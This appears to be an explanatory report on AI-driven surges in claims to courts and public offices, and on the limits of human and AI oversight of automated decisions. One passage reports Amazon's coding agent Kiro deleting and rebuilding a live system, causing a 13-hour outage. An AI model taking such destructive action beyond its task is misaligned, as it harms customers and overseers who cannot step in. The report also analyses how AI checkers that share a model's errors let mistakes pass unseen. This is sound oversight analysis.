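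As complaints become easier to write, they take officials longer to handle. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, estimates that a typical complaint to a council has grown from about two pages to about twenty, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. At 500 words a page and an average reading speed, that is 42 minutes of reading instead of four. The longest complaint she knows of is 200 pages, which would take seven hours. Her figures are based on her members' impressions rather than a count. The letters also tend to cite foreign or invented law, which somebody has to check, and officials can't ignore them. The UK's information regulator has told authorities that a freedom of information request drafted by AI still counts as a request.

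### Eighty-four possible floods

Schmitz and colleagues use the term *agentic flooding* for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, and the surge substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now search the web.

The study used language models to search for affected services in 13 areas of government in 12 countries. The models named 2,288 candidates, then researched and reviewed nearly all of them, and a person checked the results. To be included, a case needed a specific way in which AI could make the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed to match, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions.

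In 87% of cases, people used AI to write text with little effort and did the rest of the process by hand. Requests had become more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some submissions to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI has caused. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. The method also misses any flood that nobody has publicly blamed on AI. They defend the cases they found by arguing that officials in so many places are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the officials read the same news, and those who want more money for an overloaded office have a reason to name a new cause. Officials can often recognise AI's style in a letter,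 so their reports are better evidence that AI makes letters longer than that it makes people send more.

The strain on courts and public offices has been moderate so far. Schmitz and colleagues expect the most trouble where a successful claim is worth a lot of money and difficult paperwork once deterred people from filing, as in courts and tax offices.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

Data from American federal courts are better because the courts record whether each side has a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. The share of cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for about two decades and was 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

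Almost all the new cases were brought by plaintiffs without lawyers. About 19,700 plaintiffs a year sued without a lawyer in the years before ChatGPT, compared with 39,167 in fiscal 2025, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. We would expect this pattern if filing had become easier, because plaintiffs choose whether to start a lawsuit, while defendants have to respond to one. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall, so many of the new plaintiffs probably would not have sued otherwise, though some may have replaced a lawyer with a chatbot.

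Shah and Levy also matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record the motions, responses and orders in each case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases in the 54 districts with full records produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The average self-represented case grew from 16.9 entries to 23.3, but most of the increase came from the number of cases, which nearly doubled. The average case with lawyers also grew, from 18.2 entries to 22.5.

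Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 to see whether AI was writing any of them. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%. The sample included lawyers' complaints and had too few from people without lawyers, so it shows that AI is writing complaints but not who is using it.

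Despite this, courts took no longer on self-represented cases than they did in 2015–2019. Outcomes hardly changed either. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. These figures leave out slower cases, which may turn out differently.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to it at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts, since prisoners use the same courts but presumably have little access to chatbots. By fiscal 2025, self-representation in ordinary cases had risen 6.6 percentage points relative to the petitions, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The comparison is weakened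 by the fact that about 90% of prisoners already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise. Part of the 6.6 points also comes from a fall in that share.

The difference between types of case is more convincing. Self-representation by plaintiffs rose from 26% to 38% in civil rights cases, where they have to write a long complaint, but did not rise in California's small claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form and lawyers are not allowed to appear.

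### British tribunals

Britain's employment tribunals hear disputes between workers and employers, and filing a claim is free. From April to June 2026, they received 14,000 claims from individuals, 28% more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). They closed 6,100, 6% fewer than a year earlier. That left 70,000 open, which would take nearly three years to close at the same pace. Blake Morgan's *Increasing concern about Employment Tribunal backlog* (2026) mentions reports of hearings set for 2030 in London and the south-east.

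New claims explain most of this backlog but not all of it. Workplace Journal's *Employment Tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026) reports that the tribunals received 50,000 individual claims and closed 26,000 in the year to March 2026. According to Blake Morgan, a law firm, claims rose 39% from the year before and closures fell 12%. The gap between claims received and claims closed must therefore have widened from about 6,000 to 24,000. The rise in claims accounts for around four-fifths of that widening, and the fall in closures accounts for the rest.

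Judge Barry Clarke, president of the employment tribunals in England and Wales, points to AI to explain a rise in claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise*. Claims usually rise when a weak economy leads to redundancies, but he sees "absolutely no sign" of that this time. The article also describes a health service employee who used the chatbot Grok to write a 282-page claim with 67 allegations. He told a judge he meant to rely on about a tenth of them but couldn't say which.

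Another possible cause is the Employment Rights Act 2025, which the government expected to increase cases by 17%, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. But longer time limits for claims took effect only in October 2026, and easier access to unfair dismissal claims follows in January 2027, according to DAC Beachcroft, another law firm. These changes can't have directly caused the earlier rise, although publicity about the Act may have encouraged people to claim.

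The clearest sign of AI is in requests for *interim relief*, an emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll until the hearing. Law Gazette reports that these requests rose from about 20 a year across Britain to about 20 a month. Few people had heard of this remedy, so chatbots are probably suggesting it. The tribunals' presidents responded with guidance, *Applications for interim relief* (2026), which Law Gazette says reminds judges that the threshold for granting such requests is high.

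Elsewhere the increase is smaller. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, 5% more than the previous record.

### What a 30% rise does to a queue

Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a month, decides 1,000 and has 2,000 waiting. A new claim then waits two months. If filings rise by 30% and the office can't decide any more than before, the queue grows by 300 a month. After $t$ months, the wait for a new claim is

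$$W(t) = \frac{2{,}000 + 300t}{1{,}000}\ \text{months}$$

The last column of the table shows the case where each claim also takes 10% longer to handle, so the office decides only 909 a month.

| Time since the rise | Claims waiting | Wait for a new claim | Wait if claims also take 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,000 | 2 months | 2.2 months |
| 1 year | 5,600 | 5.6 months | 7.4 months |
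| 2 years | 9,200 | 9.2 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 12,800 | 12.8 months | 17.7 months |

The wait keeps growing until the office adds staff or people give up. Hiring 30% more staff after a year would cut the wait to 4.3 months, but the queue would stay at 5,600 claims. The office would have to decide 1,600 claims a month to get the queue back to 2,000 within another year.

Suppose that 400 of the original 1,000 claims deserved to succeed. If only 30 of the 300 extra claims do, about a third of all claims are good. An office that takes them in order will then uphold about 330 a month, down from 400, even though more people with good claims have applied. If 180 of the extra claims are good, it will uphold about 446. If the new claims are as good as the old ones, it will still uphold 400 a month, but people will wait longer. When an office's capacity is fixed, easier filing gets more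 people what they are owed only if the new claims are better on average than the old ones.

Unlike this office, American federal courts roughly doubled the number of self-represented cases they finished within 180 days, from about 2,000 a quarter to over 4,000. Judges can dismiss many cases early, from the written filings alone, which takes much less time than a hearing. The harm from a flood of claims therefore depends a good deal on how quickly an office can reject bad ones.

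### Are the new claims any good?

People may at last be claiming what they are owed. Appeals over British welfare benefits rose 55% in a year, to 46,000 in April to June 2026. Claimants won 60% of the appeals that reached a hearing, the same share as a year earlier, but it is too early to tell whether the extra appeals are as good as the old ones. The average case was 37 weeks old when the tribunal closed it, so most of these claimants appealed before the surge. The figures also don't show how many claimants used AI.

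The American data cover more of the new cases. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, so several hundred more self-represented people a quarter are probably getting something. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, so there were roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. Some defendants will have settled weak cases because fighting them would have cost more.

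Some of the new plaintiffs clearly had a real grievance. In Vermont, lawsuits filed without a lawyer rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all of them asked a judge to make the immigration agency decide a delayed application. Shah and Levy found an online guide that recommended drafting the lawsuit with Microsoft's Copilot and paying a lawyer $150 to polish it. But a court order to decide one application may simply move that applicant ahead of others who didn't sue.

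Complaints filed by people without lawyers are dismissed more often when they look AI-written. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored such complaints in civil rights cases and a mixed group of claims under other federal laws, looking for even sentence length, varied vocabulary and words that AI overuses. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with high-scoring complaints and 53.6% of the rest, even though the high-scoring complaints cited more law. He describes this as access to drafting without effective access to justice.

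This fits with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes hardly changed, because only about 18% of the cases that had ended in Cohen-Sasson's comparison had high scores, and their extra dismissals would raise the overall rate by little more than one percentage point. His method also can't detect people who used AI carefully and rewrote its output in their own words. The plaintiffs with high scores were mostly first-time filers (79%, against 70% of the others), so a few habitual litigants don't account for the pattern.

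Figures from the ombudsman for Wales, who investigates complaints about public services, are less encouraging. Complaints rose 10% in 2024–25 to a record 3,500, and her staff told a committee that AI was contributing to the increase (Haines, *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints*). The share of cases in which she found a fault and intervened fell from 20% to 18% (Shipton, 2025, *‘Staggering’ rise in Ombudsman complaints*). If the number of closed cases also rose 10%, the office did more work to find about the same number of faults. One year's change is weak evidence, though, and complaints had been rising since before the pandemic.

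Judges disagree about the quality of the new filings. The legal news service Law360 quotes Renée Marie Bumb, chief federal judge in New Jersey, who says they contain sophisticated arguments but often ignore basic matters such as whether the deadline has passed. James Boasberg, chief federal judge in Washington, D.C., finds them longer but more coherent than before.

On this evidence, the extra claims in American courts are about as good as the old ones or slightly worse. Those courts have kept up, so more people win something, though many more lose. In a British tribunal that can't keep up, claims of the same quality would mostly make people wait longer.

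### Whom each response would exclude

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually with a small measure, such as advice on using AI. The bigger options differ in who would lose out.

| Response | Effect on the workload | Who could lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | fewer claims, especially for small sums | people without savings, and anyone owed less than the fee |
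| Length limits | less to read, but no fewer claims | people with complicated cases |
| Fixed forms | faster to process, but easy for AI to fill in | people whose problem fits none of the boxes |
| Identity checks, with a limit per person | less mass filing | people without documents, and those who need to stay anonymous |
| AI triage | more claims handled per official | people with unusual cases that the model misreads |
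| Simpler or automatic entitlements | no need to apply | people whose records are missing or wrong |

Fees are quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests. But they deter people who can't afford them as well as people who doubt their case. From 2013, Britain charged up to £1,200 for an employment claim. Claims fell by about two-thirds, and in 2017 the Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful because they denied people access to justice. In the immigration tribunal, which still charges, 17% of the appeals closed in April to June 2026 (about 2,900) ended because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier. Judges allowed 38% of the appeals they decided, so hundreds of the unpaid ones might well have succeeded.

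A filing fee doesn't necessarily prevent a surge in claims. Suing in an American federal court costs $405, yet filings by people representing themselves rose by more than half. Courts waive the fee for people who can't afford it, but the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% to 36%, so most of the growth came from people who paid.

Length limits are probably the least harmful quick measure, because a chatbot can shorten a letter as easily as it can pad one. Some British ombudsmen have introduced them, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. A state judge in Washington told Law360 that two or three pages would help her most, covering who the person is, what they want and why they should get it. An office could ask for the same and make exceptions for complicated cases.

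Identity checks work best against organised campaigns and companies that file claims in bulk, but do little about a million people who each send one letter. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems partly because such systems can fill in details the government already has, which would make applying easier for people who struggle with forms. The Netherlands responded to a surge in objections to property valuations with a narrower measure, which stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of claim but left individual owners free to object.

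AI could also help officials read the claims and comments they receive. In a quarter of the cases in the study, governments had introduced AI tools in response, mostly for a single step such as summarising comments. Like any shared system, a triage model can repeat its mistakes, so if it wrongly puts a claim at the bottom of the pile, it will probably do so again when the person refiles. The staff who might catch the mistake are short of time. Under current guidance, American federal judges can't use AI to draft opinions.

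mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes two less familiar approaches. The British Academy, which funds research, chooses at random among applications above a certain score, so applicants gain nothing by polishing theirs further. That is reasonable for a grant but not for money the state already owes someone. mySociety, a British charity, also publishes the answers to information requests made through its website, so that the next person with the same question needn't ask.

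Automatic payment would do the most to reduce claims, because people would get the money without writing a letter. But it can take years and new laws, and it requires the government to link people's records, which creates privacy risks. Better first decisions would also help. Claimants won about 12,000 benefit appeals at hearings in April to June 2026. Some had new evidence, but in the other cases a correct first decision would have spared the claimant and the tribunal an appeal.

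## Can people check decisions that far outnumber them?

People can check a few of an AI system's decisions carefully or all of them badly, unless the office employs an enormous staff. Suppose a system decides a million claims a day and a person spends two minutes checking each one. In an eight-hour day of 480 minutes, the office would need

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 2}{480} \approx 4{,}200\ \text{full-time reviewers}$$

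In a two-minute review, reading a 300-word letter at average speed takes 76 seconds, which leaves only 44 seconds to look at the file and judge the decision. Twenty-page complaints like those British councils now receive would take about 42 minutes each to read, and reading a million of them a day would take 87,500 people. At that volume, 100 reviewers could give each claim 2.9 seconds.

### Ways to supervise

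Few organisations would hire 4,200 reviewers, so most have to check less. The table compares the main options for the same million decisions, at two minutes per case.

| Method | Reviewers needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | about 4,200 | errors that hurried reviewers wave through |
| Review exceptions | 83, if the system refers 2% of cases | mistakes in cases that looked routine |
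| Check a random sample | 13, for 3,000 cases | rare failures, and most individual errors |
| Audit past decisions | depends on the depth of the audit | anything nobody recorded; it also comes after the harm |
| Set limits in advance | few, once the limits are in place | harms that nobody thought to limit |

Reviewing exceptions works well if most of the system's errors are in the cases it refers. Suppose it gets 10,000 of the million claims wrong, and 6,000 of those are among the 20,000 it refers to a person. Careful reviewers could correct the 6,000, but the other 4,000 wrong decisions would go out unreviewed.

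An audit can reveal patterns that no single file contains, such as the racial disparity in some of the pymetrics positions. A recruiter checking applications one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the disparity.

Limits set in advance are the only method here that can act as fast as the software. If a faulty system pays 400 people a minute, a cap of 1,000 payments would stop it after two and a half minutes. The cap has to be connected to the system, and Knight Capital's $2 million limit was not. A spending limit also doesn't stop wrongful refusals, because the office spends nothing when it refuses a claim.

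Many organisations rely on the people affected to report mistakes. American data on Medicare Advantage, the private health plans mainly for people over 65, show how little this can reveal. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that the plans refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. The number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 310,000, if every refusal that wasn't appealed was correct, to nearly 2.6 million, if those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Some appeals probably succeeded because of new evidence, and the figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved. A careful check of 1,000 refusals chosen at random would have given the share of wrong ones to within about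 three percentage points.

### How large a sample?

If errors occur at a rate $p$, the chance that a random sample of $n$ cases contains at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the office needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Errors occur once in | Cases to check | Working days for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 299 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | about 30,000 | 125 |
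| 100,000 | about 300,000 | 1,250 |

The sample size people need to check a system hardly depends on how many decisions it makes. About 3,000 cases are enough to look for an error that occurs once in a thousand decisions, whether the system makes a million decisions or a billion. Sampling is therefore the only form of human checking that can keep up as the number of decisions grows.

Random sampling is much less useful for finding a failure confined to a small group. Suppose the system mishandles every claim from people who have changed their name and moved abroad, and they are one claimant in 10,000. At a million claims a day, that is 100 people, but a sample of 3,000 would have only a 26% chance of including any of them. If staff already suspected the problem, they could find it at once by pulling a few of those people's files. Without that suspicion, they would need to check about 30,000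 randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Errors that many copies make together are easier to find by sampling, provided the office samples every batch. If all the copies misread a new form and get 11% of a batch wrong, checking 26 random cases from that batch gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Finding one error in a sample of 3,000 cases doesn't establish how common such errors are, because the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 120,000 to one in 540. Checking a sample also leaves most errors uncorrected. If 1% of the million decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about 30 of the 10,000 errors, and someone still has to find the rest by working out what caused those 30.

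The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half the errors, the office has to review twice as many cases.

### How well do people check?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output less carefully than one should. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in 1999 with a simulated flight. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and made recommendations. Participants without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice even when instruments that were always right showed otherwise.

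*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that later research has mostly confirmed the problem. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. London police using live face recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Explaining a system's advice can make matters worse, because people tend to trust advice more when it is explained, even if it is wrong.

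Time pressure also makes decisions harder to check. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes media investigations which found that Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets in Gaza, partly because analysts were under pressure to approve them quickly.

People also make mistakes when they overrule a system. American judges often depart from a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk, but Green finds that they typically do so to detain people whom the tool would release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Frequent disagreement is therefore poor evidence of good supervision, although some official guidance treats it as a sign that people are really deciding.

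Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, which an agency can get round by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people, and that they all make faulty systems look safe enough to use and tend to shift blame to the person who approves the decision.

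Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory. A score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, but then it has to be good enough to rely on, and the judge is in a poor position to tell whether it is.

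He proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that any human checking works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This would stop some bad systems before they harmed anyone. It would do less about faults that appear after approval, such as those introduced by an update, so an agency would still need to sample decisions and check them.

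The evidence is weaker for some kinds of work than for others. Much of the research Green reviews concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and a reviewer can't look up the answer. It is easier to check whether a letter mentions a late payment, because the answer is on the page. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. But the reviewers in Consult's largest trial may have deferred to the tool, since they saw its labels first.

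One fairly simple remedy is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the system's answer. Green cites experiments in which this helped. Reviewers then save no time by starting from the system's answer, so the method suits a sample of 3,000 much better than a million cases.

### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna had a doctor sign every refusal of a certain kind. ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. Spending two minutes on each request would have occupied nearly 30 doctors full time for those two months.

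The system, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", checks the diagnosis on a bill against a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a *medical director*, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims. Former employees said the directors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One described submitting 50 in ten seconds.

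Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, even though the test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

Nobody spent longer because careful review was expensive. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without looking at them. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list and expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Careful review by a doctor would have used up much or all of that saving.

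Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. In a longer statement, Cigna said that it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures, after treatment, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx covers. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and most patients pay nothing extra. If the 94% also holds for early 2022, the 300,000 refusals came from about five million claims. These points make the harm smaller than the headline number suggests, but they don't explain what a doctor could contribute in 1.2 seconds of review.

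Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise to have a medical director decide, because doctors used the system. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not read its health plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' account, doctors could not even supervise the system at 1.2 seconds a claim. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the facts alleged are true, so this was not a finding about what Cigna did.

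Cigna won on other points. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna also produced evidence that three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, had never had a claim go through PxDx. The remaining patients could still pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and Courthouse News reports that some could also continue under California's unfair competition law.

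In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a filing by both sides, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The filing also mentions a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut, and gives a trial date of November 30, 2027 for the California case. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the California plaintiffs asked on October 30 to represent a class of three million people. No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law.

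### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. For most uses of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

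The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but Green's evidence suggests that awareness won't be enough. Article 14 also requires oversight to suit the risks, the setting and how independently the system works, but it sets no minimum time per case or ratio of reviewers to decisions. Regulators and courts will therefore have to decide whether a few seconds per case can count as effective oversight.

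These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now begin on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

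Even then, the Act might not cover a system like PxDx. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, which is how Cigna describes PxDx. The distinction would matter little to a patient who receives a refusal after 1.2 seconds of review.

### How many agents can one person direct?

Supervising agents is harder than checking separate decisions, because agents take many steps and the supervisor has to remember what each agent is trying to do. In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani puts his own limit at three or four coding agents at once. He finds that three well-reviewed agents produce more usable code than six he is only half watching. Each time he returns to an agent, he has to recall its task and its earlier choices, and meanwhile he worries about what the others may be getting wrong. He quotes the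 programmer Simon Willison, who found that running four agents left him exhausted by 11 in the morning.

This is the experience of two programmers and not a controlled study, but simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If an agent works for $T$ minutes and a person then needs $r$ minutes to review the result, that person can keep up with at most

$$N = \frac{T}{r}$$

agents. Osmani plans two-hour sessions and allows 30 minutes to review each agent's work, so $N = 120/30 = 4$. If getting back into each task takes another ten minutes, the limit falls to three.

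Faster agents make this worse unless their work also becomes quicker to check. If an agent finished the same job in 40 minutes, one person could keep up with only one agent. If an agent worked for two hours and the result took two minutes to check, the same person could keep up with 60. OpenAI's staff could run 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem partly because a computer could check the proof, so they didn't have to read most of what the agents wrote.

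Most work has no such test. Li and Bye forecast 30 to 170 million agents. If all of them needed supervision as close as Osmani's, supervising them would occupy roughly 8 to 40 million people.

### Using AI to check AI

A second model can read all the decisions as fast as the first one makes them and refer only the suspicious ones to people. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

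Suppose the checker reviews the same million decisions, with 10,000 errors, and catches 90% of the errors but wrongly flags 1% of the correct decisions. It would flag 9,000 errors and 9,900 correct decisions, which 79 people could review in a day, and miss 1,000 errors. If half of the errors came from something both models misread, and the checker caught none of those but still caught 90% of the rest, it would flag 4,500 errors and miss 5,500. Reviewers would then receive 14,400 cases instead of 18,900, so a manager who watched only the number of flags might conclude that the system had improved.

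Using a model from another developer as the checker may help, though different models often choose the same wrong answer. It is usually better to give the checker information the first model didn't have, such as the bank's record of when a payment arrived, or to replace the checker with an ordinary program if the rule is simple enough. For example, a program can compare two dates without having to interpret a letter.

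People can measure how many errors the checker misses by reviewing a random sample of the decisions it passed, as long as they don't see either model's answer first. In a sample of 3,000, careful reviewers would find about three errors if the two models err independently and about 17 if they share half their errors. At two minutes a case, the review would take 13 people a day.

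## Who answers for harm done by many copies at once?

Suppose a sample reveals that a ministry's AI system has wrongly refused 10,000 claims. Someone has to explain what went wrong, reopen the cases, pay the claimants and perhaps take the blame. *Accountability* covers all four tasks, but different people may be responsible for them, and nobody may be responsible for some. An engineer may be able to explain the refusals but have no power to reverse them. An insurer can pay for a mistake it had no part in, and a minister can resign without any claimants being paid.

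When many copies of an AI system make the same mistake in 10,000 cases, one explanation and one correction may cover them all. Compensating the victims and deciding who deserves the blame are harder.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine does harm, nobody may deserve the blame. He starts from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary product, the instructions for use determine who had control. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down the house, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

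Matthias then imagines a Mars rover that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound learning method, but the rover chose its route partly from experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that neither had enough control to deserve blame. He doesn't think society will give up such machines, so it has to find another way to deal with this *responsibility gap*.

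Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while they work. Deployed copies of today's models generally don't, but even with fixed weights, not every answer is predictable. Matthias also points out that people can't see what a neural network has learned by looking inside it. They have to infer it from tests, and no set of tests includes every letter a claimant might write.

Scale weakens the argument in a different way. A developer can't predict which claims its model will get wrong, but tests on a few thousand cases may show that it gets about 1% wrong. Matthias dismisses such figures because a good average doesn't rule out a particular error. That is reasonable in another of his examples, where one lift leaves one executive waiting, but it is less convincing for a ministry that has a million claims to decide and knows in advance that about 10,000 decisions will be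 wrong. The ministry may still be right to use the model if its clerks would make more mistakes, but it can't say that the errors were unforeseeable. The argument is stronger for a rare failure that affects a whole batch at once and that no reasonable test would have revealed.

### Many hands, and the nearest one

Sometimes it is hard to say who is responsible because so many people had some control. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, take up the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *problem of many hands*, in which responsibility for a collective outcome spreads across so many people that nobody seems to answer for it. A wrong refusal could involve the company that supplied the data, the developer, the deployer that wrote the instructions and the official who approved the result. Each can truthfully say that the others could have prevented it.

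People often find someone to blame anyway, and *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that it tends to be the nearest human. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who serves as a *moral crumple zone* takes the blame for a failure largely outside their control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up, which put the plane into a stall. When the angle became extreme, the stall warning stopped because the computer treated the reading as invalid. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the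 warning came back. American news reports focused on the crew's confusion. CNN mentioned only later in its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish accepts that the pilots made fatal mistakes, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the people who designed the controls, the training and the maintenance schedule. She sees the same pattern in the response to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been switched off.

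One exception to this pattern is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians largely escaped blame. Elish thinks this was because they couldn't have known the machine was malfunctioning, and because investigators had months to find the software error before the press reported it. She is writing about public perceptions, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often blame goes to the wrong person.

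Companies can also create a crumple zone by requiring a person to approve what the software does. Medsker and Virmani argue that this approval often protects the company more than the public, because the reviewer has neither the time nor the information to overrule the software. Cigna's doctors, who signed denials in 1.2 seconds, were in roughly that position, although the patients sued the company, not the doctors.

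Medsker and Virmani give the example of an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Amazon had assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a defect in a tool that shows customers their cloud computing costs. Kiro deleted the live system and rebuilt it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Medsker and Virmani object that nobody could have stepped in fast enough to stop the agent. Amazon had a point, since the permissions were a human choice. But the company, not the engineer, had chosen to let the agent act alone, and had never extended its rule that two people must approve such changes to cover AI agents.

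### The company that deployed it

The usual reply to Matthias is that someone always decided to use the machine. People chose its task, set its permissions and expected to profit from it, so it is fair for them to bear the cost when it fails, even if nobody foresaw the particular failure. This reply works better for deciding who should pay than for deciding who deserves blame.

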